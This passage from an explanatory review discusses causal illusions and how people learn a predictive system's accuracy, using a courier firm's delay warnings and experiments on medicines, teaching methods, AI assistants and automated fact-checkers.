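Of the 80 parcels with a warning, 64 (80%) are late, as are 16 of the 20 without one (also 80%). ΔP is therefore zero, and the warnings don't help the firm predict which parcels will be late. Even so, 68 of the 100 predictions are correct.

Luck alone produces this figure. If a system gives warnings at random to a share *w* of cases, and the outcome occurs in a share *p*, its expected accuracy is

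*wp* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)

The table below shows what happens to 100 parcels when warnings and late parcels are common or rare.

| Warnings | Late parcels | Right warnings | False alarms | Misses | Right all-clears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% |
| 20 | 80 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 32% |
| 80 | 20 | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 32% |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 68% |

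ΔP is zero in every row. The system with 80 warnings and 80 late parcels is exactly as accurate as the one with 20 of each, but nearly all of its correct predictions are the memorable kind, a warning followed by a late parcel. Most of the other system's correct predictions are for parcels that had no warning and arrived on time.

Psychologists use the term causal illusion for the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. The illusion is stronger when the outcome is frequent (the outcome-density effect) and when the supposed cause is frequent (the cue-density effect). In their experiments the supposed cause is usually a treatment, which corresponds to the warning from a predictive system.

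### Frequent outcomes and frequent causes

The teaching study by Double and colleagues consisted of six experiments on the outcome-density effect. In the first, 80 people saw the exam results of 30 students and rated a new teaching method from −100 (harmful) to 100 (effective). The method made no difference to the results. When 20 of the 30 students did well, the average rating was 21. When only 10 did well, it was −8, which was not reliably different from zero.

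Frequent success can even hide harm. In another of the experiments, 60% of students taught by the new method got high marks, compared with 80% of those taught the ordinary way. Participants still gave the method an average rating of 13. Other participants saw the same 20-point disadvantage among students who mostly did badly (20% against 40%) and rated the method at −17.

Professional experience did not prevent the effect. Double and colleagues repeated one experiment with 80 working teachers. One group saw marks that averaged 80 and the other saw marks that averaged 50, regardless of the teaching method. The teachers rated the method 29 when marks were high and 15 when they were low. Marks were spread evenly around the average in both groups, so neither group saw more students above the class average than the other. The teachers apparently responded to how good a mark of 80 seems in general.

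The teachers did not make this mistake when they estimated the average mark under each method. They estimated 64 for the new method and 63 for ordinary teaching. In the experiment with the harmful method, participants estimated 44 for the new method and 59 for the ordinary one, averaged over both groups. So people who had seen mostly high marks could rate a method as helpful even though participants, on average, estimated that its students scored lower.

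In *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, Blanco and Matute (2019) asked internet users to imagine a space colony threatened by armoured aliens, some of which hatched with a mutation that left them without armour. For each of 50 eggs, participants decided whether to spray a chemical that might produce the mutation, and then saw what hatched. The chemical had no effect. In one experiment, 35 of the 50 eggs produced mutants, and participants with no special preparation rated the chemical's effectiveness at 51 out of 100. In the other, 15 eggs produced mutants, and the corresponding group's rating was 24. The comparison is a little loose because it is between separate experiments, but the task was otherwise the same.

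When mutants were common, unprepared participants who sprayed more eggs also rated the chemical as more effective. The link was much weaker when mutants were rare, and could have been due to chance. Chow and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier experiments where the researchers controlled how often the cause occurred. Frequent causes strengthened the illusion, particularly when the outcome was also frequent. The table of parcels helps explain this. If 80 parcels are late, extra random warnings are mostly right, but if only 20 are late, they are mostly false alarms, and a manager who reads the record will see 64 false alarms.

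### What people expect to happen anyway

A success rate means little without some idea of what would have happened otherwise. In Blanco and Matute's example, a doctor tries a new medicine on ten patients and three recover. If the patients had flu, the medicine seems useless, because nearly everyone recovers from flu. If they had cancer, it seems remarkable. The doctor's record contains no untreated patients, so readers estimate their recovery rate from what they already know.

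Blanco and Matute tested this by giving half of their participants a preview of 20 unsprayed eggs. In the first experiment, with 65 participants, 14 of these eggs produced mutants, and participants read that this number was very high. All participants then saw the same evidence from 50 eggs, 70% of which produced mutants. Those who had seen the preview rated the chemical at 33, compared with 51 for those who had not. In the second experiment, with 130 participants, only 6 of the 20 preview eggs produced mutants, and the later rate was 30%. This time the preview raised the rating from 24 to 32. This second difference was only just statistically significant by the usual standard, so it is less certain than the first.

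Participants who saw no preview guessed beforehand that about 40 in 100 eggs would produce mutants. When 70% did, many participants may have attributed the difference to the chemical, even though the eggs they had left untreated produced mutants just as often.

The expected base rate should affect how much a correct warning counts in a system's favor. Suppose that 90% of a good system's warnings come true, while a useless system's warnings come true at the base rate. If the base rate is 80%, the good system's warnings are only 1.1 times as likely to come true as the useless system's (0.9/0.8). If the base rate is 10%, they are nine times as likely (0.9/0.1). A manager who is used to rare delays is therefore right to be impressed by a few correct warnings, but should be much less impressed by them once a strike makes delays common.

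Blanco and Matute favour an explanation of this kind. They draw on an analysis by Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen, who argued that when a cause and an outcome are both rare, cases where they occur together deserve the most weight. Since many things people try to predict or explain are rare, giving most weight to such cases could usually work well but mislead them when events are common. The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. When Blanco and Matute asked participants whether an example from each cell was mere chance or compelling evidence, the answers did not clearly differ between those who had seen a preview and those who had not.

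### Why the illusion arises

One explanation is that people give too much weight to cell A, where the cause and the outcome occur together. But someone might instead keep a tally of the parcels, adding one point for each correct prediction and subtracting one for each error. This amounts to judging the system by its accuracy, and it produces both density effects even without extra weight on cell A. The tally is 36 when warnings and late parcels are both common, and −36 when only one of them is.

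Right warnings might impress people more than right all-clears because people weight the four cells unequally. In *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021) report that earlier researchers generally found the most weight on cell A (here, right warnings), less on B and C (errors), and the least on D (right all-clears). Suppose a right warning adds 1 to a system's score, a right all-clear adds 0.4, and an error subtracts 0.5. The system with 80 warnings and 80 late parcels then scores about 50, while the equally accurate system with 20 of each scores only about 14.

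It matters how the weights enter the calculation. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues give a weighted version of ΔP:

weighted ΔP = *w*<sub>a</sub>A / (*w*<sub>a</sub>A + *w*<sub>b</sub>B) − *w*<sub>c</sub>C / (*w*<sub>c</sub>C + *w*<sub>d</sub>D)

With the same weights as before, this formula gives 0.06 for 80 warnings and 80 late parcels. With 80 warnings and only 20 late parcels it gives 0.10, so the illusion would be stronger when the outcome is rare, the opposite of what the experiments found. The result also doesn't depend on the number of warnings, because the formula compares proportions within each row. Too much weight on cell A therefore explains the two density effects well if people keep something like a tally, but not if they compare rates in this way.

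Another explanation treats the illusion as unfinished learning. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a few early coincidences can build a link between the cause and the outcome. As the learner sees more cases where the outcome occurs without the cause, credit shifts to the background (whatever is present in every case) and the link fades. On this account, people believe in a useless treatment because they have not yet seen enough patients.

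If that were the main reason, a longer record should reduce the illusion. But Moreno-Fernández and colleagues describe an experiment by Itxaso Barberia and others in which increasing the number of cases from 48 to 288 did not weaken it. The theory also explains only part of the alien-egg results. It can explain why a preview with many mutants lowered the ratings, since people would already have attributed the mutants to the background. But by the same reasoning, a preview with few mutants should have made little difference or lowered the ratings slightly, and it raised them.

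The illusion may also depend on how readily people say that two things are related. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a bias towards one answer. An officer who finds a link in every record will recognise all the useful systems but will also call the useless ones useful, because the officer has a strong bias and no ability to tell them apart.

Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, measured both in 371 students. On each trial a student could click on a yellow circle, and then gained 10 points, lost 10 points or saw no change. Half of the time a click had caused the event, and otherwise the event would have happened anyway. The student chose between two coloured circles, meaning "I did it" and "I didn't do it", and found out whether the choice was right.

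The researchers calculated each score as half the logarithm of a product of two odds. The discrimination score uses the odds of a right answer when the click caused the event and when it did not. The bias score uses the odds of answering "I did it" in the same two situations. A student who is right about 80 of 100 events caused by a click and 60 of 100 others has odds of 4 and 1.5 of being right, which gives a discrimination score of 0.39 if the logarithm is to base 10. The student's odds of answering "I did it" are 4 and 0.67, which gives a bias score of 0.21. A discrimination score of zero would mean guessing, and a bias score of zero would mean no preference for either answer.

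By the second half of the session, students were right about 80% of the time, but they leaned towards answering "I did it", most strongly when they had gained points. How well they told events they had caused from events they hadn't did not differ reliably between gains, losses and no change. The half of the students who were best at telling them apart were also more biased than the other half, so confusion alone does not explain the bias. Coincidence did confuse students somewhat, though. Those who often clicked during trials where clicks had no effect were worse at recognising that they had not caused the event.

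Gomes-Ng and colleagues kept all trial types equally frequent, so their experiment does not test the density effects. They cite earlier signal-detection studies in which frequent outcomes or frequent causes made people more willing to report a relationship but no worse at detecting one. This fits what people in the other experiments knew about the frequencies. After rating the chemical at 51 out of 100, the unprepared participants in Blanco and Matute's first experiment estimated that 100 sprayed eggs would produce 52 mutants and 100 unsprayed eggs would produce 60, which would make the chemical slightly counterproductive.

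The most plausible reading is that people often learn the two rates reasonably well but fail to compare them when judging the system overall. A bias in the final judgment and too much weight on cell A could both contribute to this failure. The weight on cell A would explain why the judgment becomes more favourable as cases with both a warning and the outcome accumulate.

### Choosing which cases to look at

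Many people who judge a system also decide which of its cases to follow up. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, gave 64 psychology students a similar choice. For each of 40 patients, the students decided whether to give a medicine and then learned whether the patient recovered. The recovery rate was 75% with or without the medicine. Students gave it to 72% of patients on average and rated its effectiveness at 54 out of 100. A second medicine raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%. Students gave it to 82% of patients and rated it at 70, only 16 points above the useless one.

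Students with stronger paranormal beliefs gave the useless medicine to more patients and rated it higher. According to Blanco and colleagues, the extra use entirely accounted for the link between paranormal belief and the higher ratings. There was no such link for the medicine that worked. The students may have used the useless medicine so often because they wanted to confirm that it worked, or just to cure people. Either way, they learned little about what happened to patients without it.

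The courier firm's manager probably chooses which parcels to check, though not which ones get a warning. The natural choice is to check those with a warning, because they need action. If the manager follows up all 80, the record shows 64 correct warnings and 16 false alarms, and the system looks 80% accurate. The record leaves out the 20 parcels without a warning, which are late just as often, so checking the other 80 more carefully cannot reveal that the warnings are useless.

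People can also stop looking at data too soon. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues showed 100 online participants medical records in blocks of nine patients. In each block, four of the six patients who took a medicine recovered, as did two of the three who did not, so the recovery rate was two thirds either way. After each block, participants could ask for another or rate the medicine. Forty-six stopped after the first block, and only six asked for a third. On average, participants rated the useless medicine 43 out of 100.

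The same participants then drew coloured beads from a box until they felt able to say which of two mixtures it contained. Those who decided after fewer beads had tended to rate the medicine as more effective. A second study with 61 students, who could stop after any patient, found much the same. The number of patients seen did not explain the connection in either study, so hasty people were apparently more prone to the illusion for some reason other than having seen less evidence.

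Stopping early is probably more harmful outside the laboratory. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues arranged the records so that the two recovery rates were equal, or nearly so, wherever a participant stopped, but in a real record the rates can differ by chance. Suppose 80% of parcels are usually late, and the manager stops after ten parcels, eight with a warning and two without. There is a 36% chance that at least one of the two without a warning arrived on time, which would make their late rate 50% or zero. If about 80% of the other eight were late, the warnings will wrongly seem informative, even to a manager who compares the two rates correctly.

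### Teaching people to compare

Explaining why the comparison matters might help people who fail to compare the rates. This had at best a marginal effect in the one experiment where Chow and colleagues decided which patients got the drug. In two others, participants chose whom to treat. One tested a short text about untreated patients in clinical trials, and the other added practice with feedback on three claims by fictitious drug companies.

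Across the two experiments, which included about 500 people, instruction lowered ratings of the useless drug by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Chow and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in behaviour, because instructed participants gave the drug to somewhat fewer patients and so saw more of what happened without it. But by their estimates, the choice of patients explains only about 3.5 points of the reduction. The remaining 3.9 or so could be due to chance, but this part is no smaller than the first, so instruction may also have helped people to interpret what they saw.

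When participants saw the totals on a single screen, the text alone lowered ratings by about 8 points, and the text with practice by about 11. The number of patients that participants chose to treat did not detectably change. In all of these experiments, however, participants who saw most patients recover still rated the drug above zero on average after instruction.

Chow and colleagues suggest that their brief reminders work as well as longer preparation like Blanco and Matute's, but the measured effect of the longer preparation was slightly larger. The preview of eggs that nobody had sprayed reduced the illusion by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Where most patients recovered, the fuller instruction reduced it by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The preview experiment was small and used a different task, so the difference may not be real. Still, the result suggests that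 a firm could try showing its staff how often parcels are late before they see any of the system's warnings.

Participants in Chow and colleagues' experiments judged the drug within minutes of reading the explanation. A manager who learns about control groups in a training course and judges a system six months later may well benefit less from the training.

### From medicines to predictive systems

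None of these experiments asked people to judge a predictive system. The main reason to expect similar errors is that a system's record has the same four cells, and correct warnings stand out just as recoveries after treatment do. The outcome-density effect also appeared with medicines, alien eggs and teaching methods, and among professionals who judged something close to their own work, so it would be surprising if it depended on the scenario.

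People may also expect a commercial system to work, as they do a medicine. Chow and colleagues point out that participants might assume a drug works because someone developed it to work. A record with frequent recoveries does little to correct this assumption, because when most patients recover without the drug, even an effective one can raise the recovery rate only slightly. A courier firm that has just paid for a warning system has similar reasons to expect it to work.

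Any rating above zero is a mistake for a medicine that has no effect, but a manager who says the useless courier system is right about 68% of parcels is correct. The manager would be wrong to conclude that the warnings help distinguish late parcels from punctual ones. Researchers studying predictive systems would therefore have to ask participants about accuracy and usefulness separately. Otherwise, they could mistake a correct judgment of accuracy for an illusion of usefulness.

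Participants in the teaching study overrated the new method's effectiveness when good marks were frequent, but their predictions of marks under the two methods did not reliably show the same distortion. In the first experiment, they predicted high marks for 63% of students taught by the new method and 47% of the others, although the method made no difference. But this gap was about the same whether good marks were common or rare. A manager deciding what to do about a parcel needs to predict how likely it is to be late, given whether the system has issued a warning. The density effects may therefore distort the manager's overall opinion of the system, and decisions such as whether to renew the contract, more than the handling of any one parcel.

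Most of the experiments also used an outcome that people wanted, such as a recovery or a good mark, while a warning usually concerns something unwelcome. The students who clicked on circles were more willing to take credit for gains than for losses. If people also credit a system more readily for good news, they may give it less credit for correctly warning of late parcels. But the firm may see each correct warning as a success. Its manager may also care much more about a missed delay than about a false alarm, whereas the medicine experiments gave participants no particular reason to treat the two errors differently.

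Given these differences, it is reasonable to expect the density effects with predictive systems, but their size is unknown. A manager can ask two questions that participants in these experiments mostly answered well: how many of 100 parcels with a warning will be late, and how many of 100 without one? If the answers are about the same, the manager has a reason to distrust a favourable overall impression.

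## How prior beliefs about a system change with its record

The courier firm's manager has a belief about the warning system's accuracy before the first parcel arrives. The seller may have promised 80%, or the manager may just expect software to be good at such predictions. When the outcomes come in, the manager has to decide how much to change that belief. People generally revise such beliefs in the right direction but rather slowly, and they carry them over from one task to the next. Whether either habit is a mistake depends on how good the evidence for the initial belief was.

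### Learning an accuracy rate

The usual standard for this kind of learning is the Beta-binomial model. Like Laplace's Rule of Succession, it adds imaginary cases to the real ones, but their number and mix depend on the prior belief. Suppose the manager expects 80% accuracy, and holds this belief about as firmly as ten real parcels would justify. The model writes the belief as Beta(8, 2), meaning eight imaginary right predictions and two wrong ones. Someone who starts with Beta(*a*, *b*) and then sees *s* right predictions among *n* should estimate the accuracy at

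(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

If the system gets 5 of its first 10 parcels right, the manager's estimate should fall from 8/10 (0.80) to 13/20 (0.65). It should stay above the observed rate of 0.50 because the ten imaginary parcels count as much as the ten real ones. A second manager with a prior of Beta(80, 20) starts with the same estimate but gives it ten times the weight, so it should fall only to 85/110, or 0.77.

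The same formula works for any proportion. The manager could use it once for parcels with a warning and once for parcels without, and the difference between the two late rates would estimate ΔP. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the result, which makes sense if the system's accuracy is fixed. If the seller changes the system every month, older outcomes should count for less.

A person who revises their estimate by only half as much as the model prescribes ends at 0.725 instead of 0.65. But someone who follows the model from a prior of Beta(24, 6) also ends at 29/40, or 0.725. Because the two people's estimates are the same, an experimenter who wants to show that people learn too slowly has to find out how firmly they held their initial beliefs.

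### Updating at half speed

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found a way to measure how strongly people hold a prior belief about an AI assistant. Before each task, they asked participants how likely the assistant was to answer correctly, and how they would revise that estimate if its next answer was right or if it was wrong. Someone with a prior of Beta(8, 2) should say 9/11 (82%) after a right answer and 8/11 (73%) after a wrong one. For any Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the gap between the two revised estimates is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so a gap of nine points means the prior has as much weight as ten observed cases, and a gap of two points means it has as much as about fifty.

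The 240 participants used the assistant for three tasks, with ten trials in each. The experimenters scripted its answers so that it was right on 30% of trials when it checked sentences for grammatical errors, 60% when it planned a day's travel and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

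Over these 7,200 trials, participants raised their estimates after right answers and lowered them after wrong ones, but by only about half as much as the model required. Biswas and colleagues found a fraction of 0.52 when they applied their strictest checks to the answers about hypothetical outcomes, which left 3,430 updates, and 0.47 with looser checks. When they filled in assumed values for people whose answers made no sense, the fraction was between 0.47 and 0.49.

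Participants changed their minds about half as much as they had said they would when answering the hypothetical questions. They may have held their beliefs more firmly than they realised. Careless answers could also have produced part of the shortfall, because randomness in the answers carries over to the "correct" steps that the researchers calculate from them, and a regression on a noisy predictor gives a slope that is too close to zero. The strictest checks should have removed many of the careless answers, but they raised the slope only a little.

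Over a longer record, "half speed" can mean two things. One person might make half the proper correction to their current estimate after each outcome, and so reach the model's estimate slowly. Another might always stop halfway between their original belief and the model's estimate, and so never reach it. The table below shows where each person would end up if they started from Beta(8, 2) and the system was right in about half of its cases, with right and wrong predictions evenly mixed.

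| Outcomes seen | The model | Half of each correction | Half of the total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.725 |
| 90 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.665 |
| 990 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Participants saw only ten outcomes in each task, and after ten outcomes the two people are almost indistinguishable. The experiment therefore shows that people learn slowly at first, but not whether a longer record would correct their judgments.

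### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

When the task changed, participants carried over part of their earlier estimate of the assistant's accuracy. If someone's final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher in an analysis that allowed for stable differences between people, and about 4 points higher in one that did not. Someone who finished the first task thinking the assistant was right 80% of the time would therefore begin the second about 9 to 13 points higher than someone who finished at 50%.

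Temperament explains some of the similarity between a person's estimates. Before the tasks, participants rated their general trust in automation on a five-point scale, and each extra point went with a first estimate about 8 points higher. Experience also carried over between tasks, which were in random order. The assistant's actual accuracy in one task predicted what participants expected in the next, but not once the analysis included what they had come to believe. This suggests that the assistant's accuracy affected later expectations by changing participants' beliefs.

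Biswas and colleagues treat all carry-over as an error, on the grounds that a rational user would reset their expectations for an unrelated task. This is right only if a system's accuracy in one task says nothing about its accuracy in another. Suppose that the courier firm's system also predicts which parcels customers will send back. Among all the systems that the firm might have bought, accuracy in the two tasks has the same average and the same spread, and correlates at ρ. The best estimate for returns is then

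average + ρ · (accuracy for late parcels − average)

A manager who doesn't know the accuracy for late parcels can use an estimate. If the correlation in accuracy between the two tasks (ρ) is 0.3 to 0.4, carrying over 3 or 4 points in every 10 is exactly right. A ρ of zero seems too low for two predictions that rely on much of the same data, since a badly built system would probably do badly at both. Grammar and travel planning have less in common, but good training may improve a language model at both. Without knowing how accuracy correlates across real systems and tasks, nobody can say whether participants carried over about the right amount.

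Within the experiment, carry-over did mislead people. Each of the three accuracy levels occurred once, so high accuracy on the first task meant lower accuracy later. If the first task had 90% accuracy, the other two averaged 45%, and if it had 30%, they averaged 75%. Participants couldn't have known this, and real systems are unlikely to follow this pattern.

Slow updating may also make a mistaken expectation last, which is more worrying. Suppose two managers begin the same task with estimates 12 points apart because of what they saw elsewhere, and each gives the initial estimate as much weight as ten cases. After the same ten outcomes, their estimates would be 6 points apart if they updated according to the model, but still 9 points apart if they updated half as fast.

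An early record can also affect how people interpret a system's later behaviour in the same task. In the last of seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, by Colombatto and Fleming (2026), 57 people watched two algorithms decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. They first saw 44 choices by each algorithm, with feedback. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second phase without feedback, both were right 65% of the time, and participants rated how confident each algorithm seemed in each choice. On average, they rated the algorithm with the better early record 59 out of 100 and the other 55.

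This effect is small after a 25-point difference in accuracy, but it is hard to say how large it should have been, because confidence is not the same as accuracy. Participants could learn that the two algorithms had become equally good only by checking the images themselves, so it was reasonable for them to keep treating the algorithms differently. A manager who stops receiving outcomes after a system's trial period is in much the same position and will probably keep judging the system by its trial.

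People can form such expectations before they see any record. In four of the other experiments, they attributed more confidence to a robot or an algorithm than to a person who behaved in the same way, with the largest difference being 64 for the machine against 52 for the person. In the first experiment, the difference was greatest at the start and shrank as participants saw more choices, as would be expected if it came from a prior belief. There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face, which people may not expect machines to do well.

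### The same record from an AI, a person or a die

If people expect different things of machines and humans, they may also learn different things from the same record. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people to test this and analysed the answers of 810, after removing the fastest and slowest. All participants saw the same 24 sequences of eight results, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next result being a success. One group was told that the results came from an AI model predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, and a second group was told that they came from a person making the same kind of prediction. For a third group, the results came from dice rolls that succeeded if they beat a hidden threshold.

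Herold and colleagues paired every sequence with a counterpart in which successes and failures were swapped, to measure how much the success rate mattered. Participants counted on success more often after a mostly successful sequence than after its counterpart. The gap was 61 percentage points for a human forecaster, 56 for an AI and 30 for dice. One of the two statistical tests showed a reliable difference between the human and the AI, and the other did not. Both showed a clear difference between the dice and the other two.

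Surprisingly, people reacted least to the dice, which were probably the most predictable of the three. Participants knew that the threshold stayed the same within a sequence. If every threshold from one to six was equally likely, six successes in eight rolls make another success about 70% likely, and two in eight make it about 30% likely. To be right most often, participants should therefore have counted on success after every mostly successful sequence and never after a mostly unsuccessful one. Hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's share price from the last five days of prices, so six correct forecasts out of eight are mostly luck. Herold and colleagues did not assess whether participants' answers were sensible, but their design suggests that people learned too little from the dice and too much from the forecasters. People may think that a record is informative only when it seems to reflect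 skill.

Other pairs of sequences contained the same results in reverse order, such as four successes at the end instead of at the beginning. Order makes no difference in the Beta-binomial model. Participants who thought they were looking at dice were 14 percentage points less likely to count on success when the successes came late. They seem to have expected the streak to end, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. For the AI and the human forecaster, the average difference was close to zero, although a more detailed analysis found a slight expectation of reversal for the AI as well. Participants showed no sign of expecting an AI's winning streak to continue.

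The experiment also suggests what people expect of an AI before they see its record. For one final round, participants chose between a sequence from an AI and one from a human. Among those who had not yet seen an AI's results, 75% to 88% chose the AI, depending on their group and on whether they were told they had done well or badly. Among those who had just seen 24 sequences from an AI whose predictions were wrong half the time, only 47% to 65% chose the AI. Some participants may simply have wanted a change, but the pattern would also make sense if people started with high expectations of the AI and its mediocre record disappointed them.

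### Learning from remembered outcomes

The Beta-binomial model describes how someone should learn, which may differ from how people do learn. A manager is unlikely to keep running totals of right and wrong predictions, and may instead form an impression from whichever parcels come to mind. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) describe a model of this process in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*. It belongs to the same family as the theories in which a loan officer judges an applicant by recalling similar borrowers, but here the person recalls occasions when they used the system.

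Each memory in the model has three parts: the situation, what the person chose to do and how it turned out. When the person faces a new decision, the model first calculates how readily each memory comes to mind. This is its activation,

A = log(Σ *t*<sub>j</sub><sup>−*d*</sup>) + noise

where *t*<sub>j</sub> is the time since the person last had that experience, the time before that, and so on, and *d* sets how fast memories fade. Frequent and recent experiences therefore have high activation. The model then adds points to memories of situations that resemble the present one. Finally, it blends the remembered outcomes into one expected value, giving more weight to memories with higher scores. With outcomes of 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, this value is an estimate of the system's accuracy.

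Suppose the manager checks one parcel an hour for ten hours, and the system is right about the first five and wrong about the last five. With *d* at 0.5, no noise, equally similar parcels and weights of *t*<sup>−*d*</sup>, the model's estimate an hour after the last parcel is 0.36. If the five errors came first, the estimate would be 0.64. The Beta-binomial model would give the same estimate in both cases.

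Herold and colleagues found that the order of results had almost no effect on how people judged an AI. This may not count against a model in which memories fade, because participants saw all eight results of a sequence together and didn't need to remember them. Biswas and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people saw outcomes one at a time and gave more weight to recent ones. A manager who looks at a full table at the end of the month may therefore judge the system differently from one who has followed the same parcels day by day.

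Carry-over also has a simple explanation in the memory model. When the courier system starts to predict returned parcels, the manager has no memories of it doing so. The closest memories are about late parcels, so the manager's estimate for the new task starts from the old one, even if the manager has never thought about whether accuracy in the two tasks is related. As outcomes for returned parcels accumulate, they have more influence on the estimate than the older outcomes because they are more recent and more similar to the cases being judged.

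Some evidence suggests that the model resembles what people do. In the task, people searched aerial images for a target. They could take an instant hint from an automated assistant that was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for a hint from a human commander who was always right. Lebiere and colleagues report that after a series of these decisions, the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was comparable to the ratings people gave after the same amount of experience.

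### Being told the accuracy and seeing it

Many people learn a system's accuracy from a manual or a salesperson before they see any outcomes. In the Beta-binomial model, this figure is a prior belief, and its strength should depend on the test that produced it. If the seller measured 80% accuracy on 1,000 parcels much like the firm's own, the manager should start from Beta(800, 200). If the system then gets 5 of the next 10 parcels right, the estimate should fall only to 79.7%, so ignoring those ten parcels would make little difference.

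It is hard to judge whether the seller's parcels were like the firm's own. A system that is right 80% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting five or fewer of its first ten cases right. Such a start might be bad luck, but it is also a reason to suspect that the seller's test does not apply to this firm. If it does not, the seller's figure should count as far fewer than 1,000 cases, and the manager should give more weight to the new outcomes.

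A stated figure can also slow learning by giving people a wrong idea of what to expect. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied a problem that closely resembles judging a warning. Of 100 projects, 15 are successes, and a test gives the right result for 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures. The test is positive for 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures, so a project that tests positive has a 12/29, or 41%, chance of being a success. Most participants who received these figures at first ignored the 15% and so answered 80%, mistaking the test's accuracy for the share of positive results that are right.

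They then faced the same problem for 200 rounds. After each round they learned whether the project was a success, and the screen kept a record of all earlier results. On average, participants first estimated a 65% chance of success for a project with a positive result, and ended just under 55%. Other participants did the same task without being told that 15 projects were successes or that the test was 80% accurate. Their estimates ended at 45%, much closer to the right answer.

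Two hundred rounds contain about 58 positive results. For someone who learned only from these outcomes, moving from 65% to 55% would be correct if the original belief deserved as much weight as about 80 cases. But the participants' belief came from misreading one number. Esponda and colleagues found that those who started at 80% responded less to the outcomes, and remembered the outcomes less accurately, than other participants. They also spent less time on each answer than people who had not received the figures. They seem to have thought they already knew the answer and had little reason to look at the record.

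Most of them changed their minds when shown a simple table, so they were not being stubborn. After the last round, Esponda and colleagues showed everyone a summary of all the outcomes they had seen, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. On a new problem, participants who had received the figures then gave more weight to the share of successes than they had at first, though still not enough.

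An accuracy figure can still help people. Participants who received both numbers could have worked out 41% in the first round, while the others needed dozens of outcomes to get close. But participants had to judge how often a warning comes true, and it was a mistake to take the 80% as a measure of that. A seller who told the manager what share of warnings come true among parcels like the firm's own would make this mistake less likely, although the experiment did not test that.

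Even a manager who knows a system's accuracy exactly must compare it with the user's own accuracy to judge whether the system is useful. A system that is right 70% of the time can help someone who is right 55% of the time, but it harms someone who is right 95% of the time and always follows it. People seem to understand this, at least partly. In one experiment, 162 students judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and did little better than chance on hard ones. They could ask for a hint from an algorithm that they knew was 70% accurate on both kinds. They asked for one on about 8% of the easy displays and between 30% and 40% of the hard ones.

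The students were right to want more help with the hard displays, but they would have done better if they had asked for it every time. Those who had practised on hard displays and seen how badly they did asked more often than those who had practised only on easy ones. Regular summaries of their own scores made no reliable difference overall. Some students may not have asked because they hoped to improve with practice or enjoyed the challenge.

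Biswas and colleagues also found that people weigh the system's accuracy against their own ability. A 10-point increase in someone's estimate of the assistant's accuracy raised by about a fifth the odds that they would let it answer, while the same increase in confidence in their own ability lowered the odds by about a seventh. Two managers who think a system is equally accurate may therefore rely on it to different degrees if one is more confident in their own ability.

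### When people already have a view about the case

Participants in the studies above had no strong feelings about whether a sentence was grammatical or a project successful. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, chose gun control, on which most Americans have an opinion. In two 2023 studies, participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership in Kentucky had led to the state's lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An automated fact-checker then told them that gun ownership had not changed, which contradicted a claim that suited people who favoured gun control.

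In the second study, 1,072 participants learned after the correction that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its reliability at 4.5 on average when the stated accuracy was 67%, and at 5.0 when it was 97%. Amaddio and colleagues also measured political stance on a seven-point scale that combined support for gun control with liberal views in general. With each step towards the liberal end, ratings fell by 0.18 points for the 67% fact-checker and by 0.08 points for the 97% one.

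When the stated accuracy was 67%, people at the two ends of the political scale differed by about 1.1 points, more than twice the effect of raising the stated accuracy to 97%. At 97%, they differed by about half a point. The evidence that stance mattered more at 67% is not very strong, because this difference in its effect was statistically significant for the combined scale but not for attitudes to gun control alone.

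One explanation is that people look for reasons to dismiss a system when its output is unwelcome, and a modest accuracy figure gives them one. Amaddio and colleagues point out that the participants may also have been reasoning sensibly from their beliefs. Someone who is fairly sure that a claim is true has a reason to think less of a fact-checker that rates it false.

The Beta-binomial model can show how large this effect should be for two people, one who is 90% sure that the claim is true and one who is 90% sure that it is false. Both give the stated accuracy as much weight as ten observed cases, and assume that the fact-checker makes mistakes equally often with true and false claims. If the stated accuracy is 67% and the fact-checker calls the claim false, the first person should lower their estimate of its accuracy to about 63% and the second should raise theirs to about 70%. If the stated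 accuracy is 97%, they should end at about 95% and 97%. The gap between them is 7 points in the first case and 2 in the second, so even rational people would disagree more about the less accurate system. The pattern in the ratings is therefore not evidence of wishful thinking, although it doesn't rule it out.

Participants saw only one correction and could not find out whether it was right, so they could judge the fact-checker only by whether it agreed with them. The study therefore shows how people react to one unwelcome verdict, not how they learn from a record. If participants had seen the fact-checker judge 50 claims and had learned the truth about each, their views on gun control should have affected their judgment of it much less.

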